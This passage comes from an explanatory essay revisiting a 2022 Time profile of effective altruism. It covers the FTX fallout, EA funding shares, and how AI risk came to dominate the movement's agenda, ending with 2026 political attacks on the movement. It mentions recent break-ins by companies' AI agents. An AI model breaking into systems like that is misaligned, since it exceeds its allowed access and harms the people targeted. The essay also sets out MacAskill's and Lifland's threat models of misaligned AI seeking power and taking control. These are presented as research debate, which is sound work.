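In August 2022, most readers of Bajekal's article would have taken MacAskill's worry about depending on billionaires to mean that a donor might change his mind or bend the movement's priorities to suit himself. The actual problem was that the donor was giving away other people's money. Readers now also know that MacAskill had heard serious complaints about one of the two billionaires. His worry sounds more abstract in the article than it needed to be, though he can hardly be blamed for not repeating four-year-old allegations to a reporter, especially if he thought events had disproved them.

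His next remark, that people misuse the ideas of every moral movement, looks almost prophetic, but it only partly fits the case. It would fit best if Bankman-Fried had stolen in order to give. Prosecutors did list charitable contributions among the uses of the money, but they also listed trading losses, investments and political donations, and the courts did not have to decide how he justified it to himself. FTX misused the ideas more clearly in its advertising. One advertisement showed Bankman-Fried's photograph beside the words "I'm on crypto because I want to make the biggest global impact for good." Effective altruism and admiring coverage of it made a cryptocurrency exchange look trustworthy, whatever the writers intended.

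MacAskill's protection against such misuse was to have "culture-setters" who prove their seriousness by giving. Bankman-Fried would have passed a loose version of this test, since he too had made a public promise. A stricter version would have separated the two men, because MacAskill had lived on a modest income for years, while Bankman-Fried still held most of the fortune he had promised to give away. But even the stricter test would not have shown whether a donor kept honest accounts.

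Robinson's *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* describes the charity's reforms after FTX collapsed, which include new chief executives, a larger finance team, a full-time legal team, better protection for whistleblowers and background checks on donors who give above a certain amount. Both boards have entirely new members. The charity used to look for board members who knew philosophy and effective altruism, but now gives more weight to management experience. It is also closing down, and its projects are becoming independent, partly so that a crisis in one does not endanger the rest.

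### What could a reporter have found in July 2022?

Bajekal could not have uncovered the fraud. The evidence was in the private records of two companies, and professional investors with far more access lost $1.7 billion. She could, in principle, have reported the 2018 walkout. Alter calls Bankman-Fried's behavior an "open secret" among the movement's leaders by the end of that year, and half of a 30-person company had left. But Alter was reporting after the collapse, when people had good reason to talk, and many still would not give their names. In July 2022 Bankman-Fried was rich and admired, and he could decide whether to fund a former employee's next employer. Some former employees had also come to think better of him, if MacAskill is right. A reporter who got them to speak would probably have had a story about a careless and untruthful boss.

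That would still have been worth a paragraph. In the New Yorker that same summer, Lewis-Kraus quoted an insider who complained about the deference Bankman-Fried received because of his money. Bajekal's distance from the movement's leaders was a disadvantage here, because nobody was likely to pass her such gossip.

Time could have asked how the movement checks its donors, an easier question that required no secret sources. Judging by Robinson's account, an honest answer would have been that the umbrella charity had not yet formalised its checks. It had about a dozen projects, no chief executive and one in-house lawyer, who started work in July 2022, the month Bajekal visited Oxford, and had no full-time counterpart in the United States. The boards had begun to discuss reforms but had mostly not carried them out. Readers would have learned more about the risk of depending on billionaires from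 a sentence or two on this than from MacAskill's comparison with Marx and Engels.

In a 2023 critique of longtermism, the philosopher Alice Crary calls Bajekal's article a "review". It is a profile, with far more about MacAskill's life and his movement than about the arguments of his book, but the mistake is understandable given the article's timing and its sympathy for the book's thesis. Crary's own objections to longtermism are mainly political and would stand even if FTX had been honest. Bankman-Fried's crimes also do not show that future people matter less or that bed nets save fewer lives.

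Many members seem to have drawn a similar line between the ideas and the people in charge. When the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed effective altruists in December 2022, most said they still trusted EA organisations, but more than 30% had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leadership. People who had already left the movement were less likely to answer, so the true loss may have been greater. The number of people who had taken the 10% pledge rose from the more than 7,000 Bajekal reported to above 10,000 by the end of 2025. This total falls only when people formally withdraw, so it is weak evidence of how many earlier pledgers still give.

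## What did the article say about AI risk, and what has happened since?

Bajekal mentions AI three times in the text of the cover story, each time in a list. Advanced AI appears with climate change, man-made pathogens and nuclear weapons among the dangers MacAskill had analysed. It appears again among Open Philanthropy's causes, after air quality and farm animals. Later, MacAskill points out that AI safety, pandemic preparedness and the prevention of nuclear war get far less money than humanitarian aid abroad. Bajekal never explains how AI could cause a catastrophe or what AI safety work involves. Readers had to follow her links to a Vox article and an older Time piece to learn more.

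The article's graphic on EA money probably had no information specific to AI. Tyler Maule compiled *Historical EA funding data* (2022) partly for Bajekal's article, and his summary puts AI, biosecurity and other longtermist work in one category. One reader of his post asked him to separate them. Another went through the FTX Future Fund's published grants and found that about $20 million of the $97 million for longtermist causes went to AI, less than the $30 million for biosecurity.

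Other writers gave AI more attention that summer. The New Yorker put "runaway A.I." in the subheading of its profile, and MacAskill's book discusses AI at length.

### The argument in the book

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill worries about two possible consequences of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of mental work that people do.

One risk is "value lock-in", in which a single set of values becomes more or less permanent. MacAskill thinks the values a society ends up with depend partly on chance, and that slavery might have survived if events had gone differently. So far no set of values has been safe from change, because rulers die and their successors want other things. AGI could change this, because the people in control of it could build their goals into software, which does not age and can be copied exactly. If one group gained enough power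 this way, its values could last as long as civilisation does. This could happen even if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted.

MacAskill also worries about AI that does not do what its makers want. Systems more capable than people, with goals of their own, might take control. For him the question is "which civilisation continues", and he thinks it is a mistake to treat a takeover simply as a kind of extinction. Some takeovers would leave humans alive, and AI agents would carry on a civilisation of some sort.

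In an endnote, MacAskill puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want) at around 3% this century, mostly in scenarios with a hot or cold war between great powers. He considers economic stagnation the most likely course for the century, at 35%, and gives faster-than-exponential growth a 30% chance.

Three weeks after the cover story, Eli Lifland (2022), in *My take on What We Owe the Future*, argued that 3% was much too low. Lifland, a forecaster, put the figure at 35%. He got there by multiplying six estimates, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened, using a framework from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith:

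- By 2100 people can affordably build AI that plans, understands the world and beats humans at the tasks that matter for gaining power (80%).
- There are strong incentives to build and deploy it (85%).
- Making it safe is much harder than making it look attractive enough to deploy (75%).
- Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage (90%).
- They permanently disempower humanity (80%).
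- The result is a catastrophe for the whole human future (95%).

The product is 0.349. Such chains are very sensitive to their inputs. Putting every step at 56% would give about 3%, which is MacAskill's figure, though he did not arrive at it that way. Lifland's group of forecasters, Samotsvety, gave 25%, and Carlsmith had raised his estimate for the period to 2070 from 5% to above 10%.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Lifland inferred that MacAskill saw only about a one-in-three chance that AI would transform the economy by 2100, while Lifland himself put it at 80%. They also disagree about how dangerous such AI would be. On those numbers, if it arrived, MacAskill thought the chance of takeover was roughly one in eleven, and Lifland thought it was a little under half.

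Lifland also worried that people who came to the movement through MacAskill's book might feel tricked when they talked to effective altruists and found that most of them considered AI the biggest longtermist priority, many by a large margin. Someone who had read only the cover story would have been even more surprised.

### Did AI crowd out everything else?

Bajekal reports a related fear that work on existential threats would displace work on the urgent, overlooked suffering that had drawn people to the movement. MacAskill answered that he wanted an adaptive community with a wide range of causes and no "intellectual monoculture".

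Spending figures from the time supported him. In *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that EA donors gave $416 million in 2019, including $185 million for global health and $40 million for AI. He called these figures extremely rough. He also looked at what the most engaged members worked on and how people at a 2020 meeting of EA organisations wanted the movement to divide its money and labour.

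| Cause | Share of money, 2019 | Share of most engaged members' work, 2019 | Ideal share of money and labour, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health and poverty | 44% | 6% | 9% |
| AI | 10% | 18% | 28% |
| Animal welfare | 13% | 10% | 8% |
| Biosecurity | 10% | 4% | 9% |

The people at that meeting came disproportionately from longtermist organisations, but Todd's ideal was similar. He hoped that other causes would grow without taking money from global health. He nevertheless advised anyone torn between global health and an area with too few resources to choose the other area by default. The members who worried had good reason to, because although the movement did spend its money on a range of causes, many of its organisers wanted a different balance.

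Global health funding was safer than these preferences suggest, because much of it came through GiveWell from donors who would not have funded anything else. In *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (November 2025), Jacco Rubens at first concluded that AI and other longtermist work was drawing money away from global health. He withdrew part of this after readers supplied missing figures. In the fuller data, GiveWell's funding held steady while total EA funding grew, so GiveWell's share fell. Rubens also quickly checked Open Philanthropy's grants and found that funding for AI was higher than in earlier years, while funding for other catastrophic risks was about the same.

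Kairos, which recruits and supports people for AI safety work, recently announced on the EA Forum that it had raised $50 million for two years from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). That is $25 million a year, well over half of what Todd estimated the entire movement spent on AI in 2019.

AI has probably taken more attention and talent than money from other causes. In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping the arrival of AGI go well. Its career advice had introduced Bajekal to effective altruism, and a student in her position today would find much less there about global poverty.

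The dispute has also changed since she described it. In 2022 it was about whether to help people suffering now or people who might live thousands of years from now. If very powerful AI arrives within a decade or two, it endangers people who are alive now, which people can care about without accepting longtermism. The remaining choice is between bed nets, whose benefits researchers have measured, and AI safety work, whose benefits may be much larger but are very hard to measure.

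### MacAskill's own work

MacAskill now works mainly on AI as a senior research fellow at Forethought, a research group. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he complained that nobody had a vision of how humans could live ethically alongside trillions of AI beings. He said, "I have no clue what that good society looks like."

Most efforts to improve the future aim to avoid outcomes of roughly zero value, such as extinction or AI takeover. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures*, an essay series published that August, that people should also work on making the futures in which humanity survives much better. This continues the argument about lock-in, since a civilisation could escape takeover and still settle permanently on mediocre values.

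MacAskill's estimate of the danger has apparently changed less than the focus of his work. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a comment in which he puts existential risk from AI at 1–10%, depending on how it is defined, a range that includes his earlier figure of 3%. He says he is more optimistic than several researchers whose broad outlook he shares. He also fears that alarm about AI takeover could lead governments to centralise AI development, which would make it easier for a few humans to seize power.

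He does seem to have changed his mind about timing. He once considered stagnation the most likely course for the century, but now plans for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (October 2026), he and his colleague Mia Taylor discussed what donors should do during and after one. They suggested spending charitable money on AI labour and argued that wealthy donors should consider handing much of their giving over to other people. This work still covers a wide range of causes, but nearly all of them now depend on AI.

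### How effective altruism is introduced in 2026

In September 2026, journalists were again explaining effective altruism to people who had never heard of it, this time starting with AI and the Trump administration. Examples include Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026) in Axios and, in Spanish, the news agency EFE's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) in ABC Color.

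*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026), published by Fortune, is the fullest of these introductions. The Department of War had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to strong-arm the military with "sanctimonious rhetoric", and another Pentagon official called its ideology dangerous. The article discusses Ord, MacAskill and the 10% pledge only after covering the officials, the AI companies and the possible end of humanity.

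The attacks were organised. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described an effort to make Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, the face of AI "doomerism".

Besides disliking effective altruists, the administration fears that regulation would let China catch up and that a slowdown would hurt a stock market buoyed by AI companies. Officials are right that effective altruists did much to put the dangers of AI on the political agenda, and voters are entitled to know who pays for that work. But the movement isn't responsible for all of the public's concern. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and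 most of those people are certainly not effective altruists.

In Todd's figures, global health received more than three times as much of the movement's money as farm animals. That doesn't support the accusation in a White House memo that the movement preferred "shrimp over families".

Peter Singer answered the officials in October with *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026). He contrasted the administration's cuts to foreign aid with GiveWell's figures, which show $1.4 billion directed to charities that it expects to save over 340,000 lives. He also mentioned that The Economist had just called effective altruism "this century's biggest idea" on its cover. He was less careful about AI, arguing that recent break-ins by companies' AI agents vindicated the movement's old warnings and defining misalignment as a propensity to want to destroy humanity. Misalignment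 ordinarily means that AI systems don't always do what their makers intend. The break-ins are good evidence of that, but much weaker evidence that such systems will wipe people out.

Critics on the left object to the movement's ties to Silicon Valley and to where its money goes. Gyauch-Lewis argued in the New Republic (*The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, 2026) that the movement gave Silicon Valley's elite a justification for hoarding wealth. Jacob Davis wrote in Jacobin (*Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself*, 2026) that its circle of concern increasingly ends at other effective altruists. Todd estimated that only 6% of the movement's funding in 2019 went to building the movement and to related research. Including AI safety grants makes Davis's charge stronger, since many of the people who do that work are effective altruists, but those grants are meant to benefit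 everyone.

Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists have become too friendly with AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future, which is almost the opposite of the administration's complaint. Both complaints have some merit, because effective altruists who fear AI have often gone to work for the companies that build it, hoping to make it safer. MacAskill's book gives some support to Williams's second point. In it, he calls it an open question how good a civilisation run by AI would be, but he still wants to prevent an AI takeover.

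Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, expects Anthropic's planned stock listing to bring the movement billions of dollars, and calls the company "basically an EA organization". Dario Amodei would disagree. He was an early figure in the movement but now distances himself from it, AFP's Thomas Urbain reported in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (eNCA, 2026). But Anthropic has other ties to the movement. Holden Karnofsky, who appears in the cover story as co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

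Zachary Robinson, who now heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told Urbain that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis but that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety". He said global health has received much more money for many years, and Maule's and Todd's figures support his claim about funding. Robinson also conceded that the movement could explain its strange-sounding ideas better, and he welcomed the public's curiosity. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can thought it good that effective altruism has no leader, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told" as a result.

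Neither reply addresses Torres's worry about Anthropic. If the company's shareholders give as much as Torres expects, mainly to AI safety, Robinson's comparison with global health may soon be out of date. Researchers who depend on those gifts would also have to judge whether Anthropic's products are safe. MacAskill told Bajekal in 2022 that he worried about relying on billionaires. Relying on Anthropic's shareholders would be a harder case than relying on Bankman-Fried, because their fortunes would come from the technology that the recipients are supposed to criticise.
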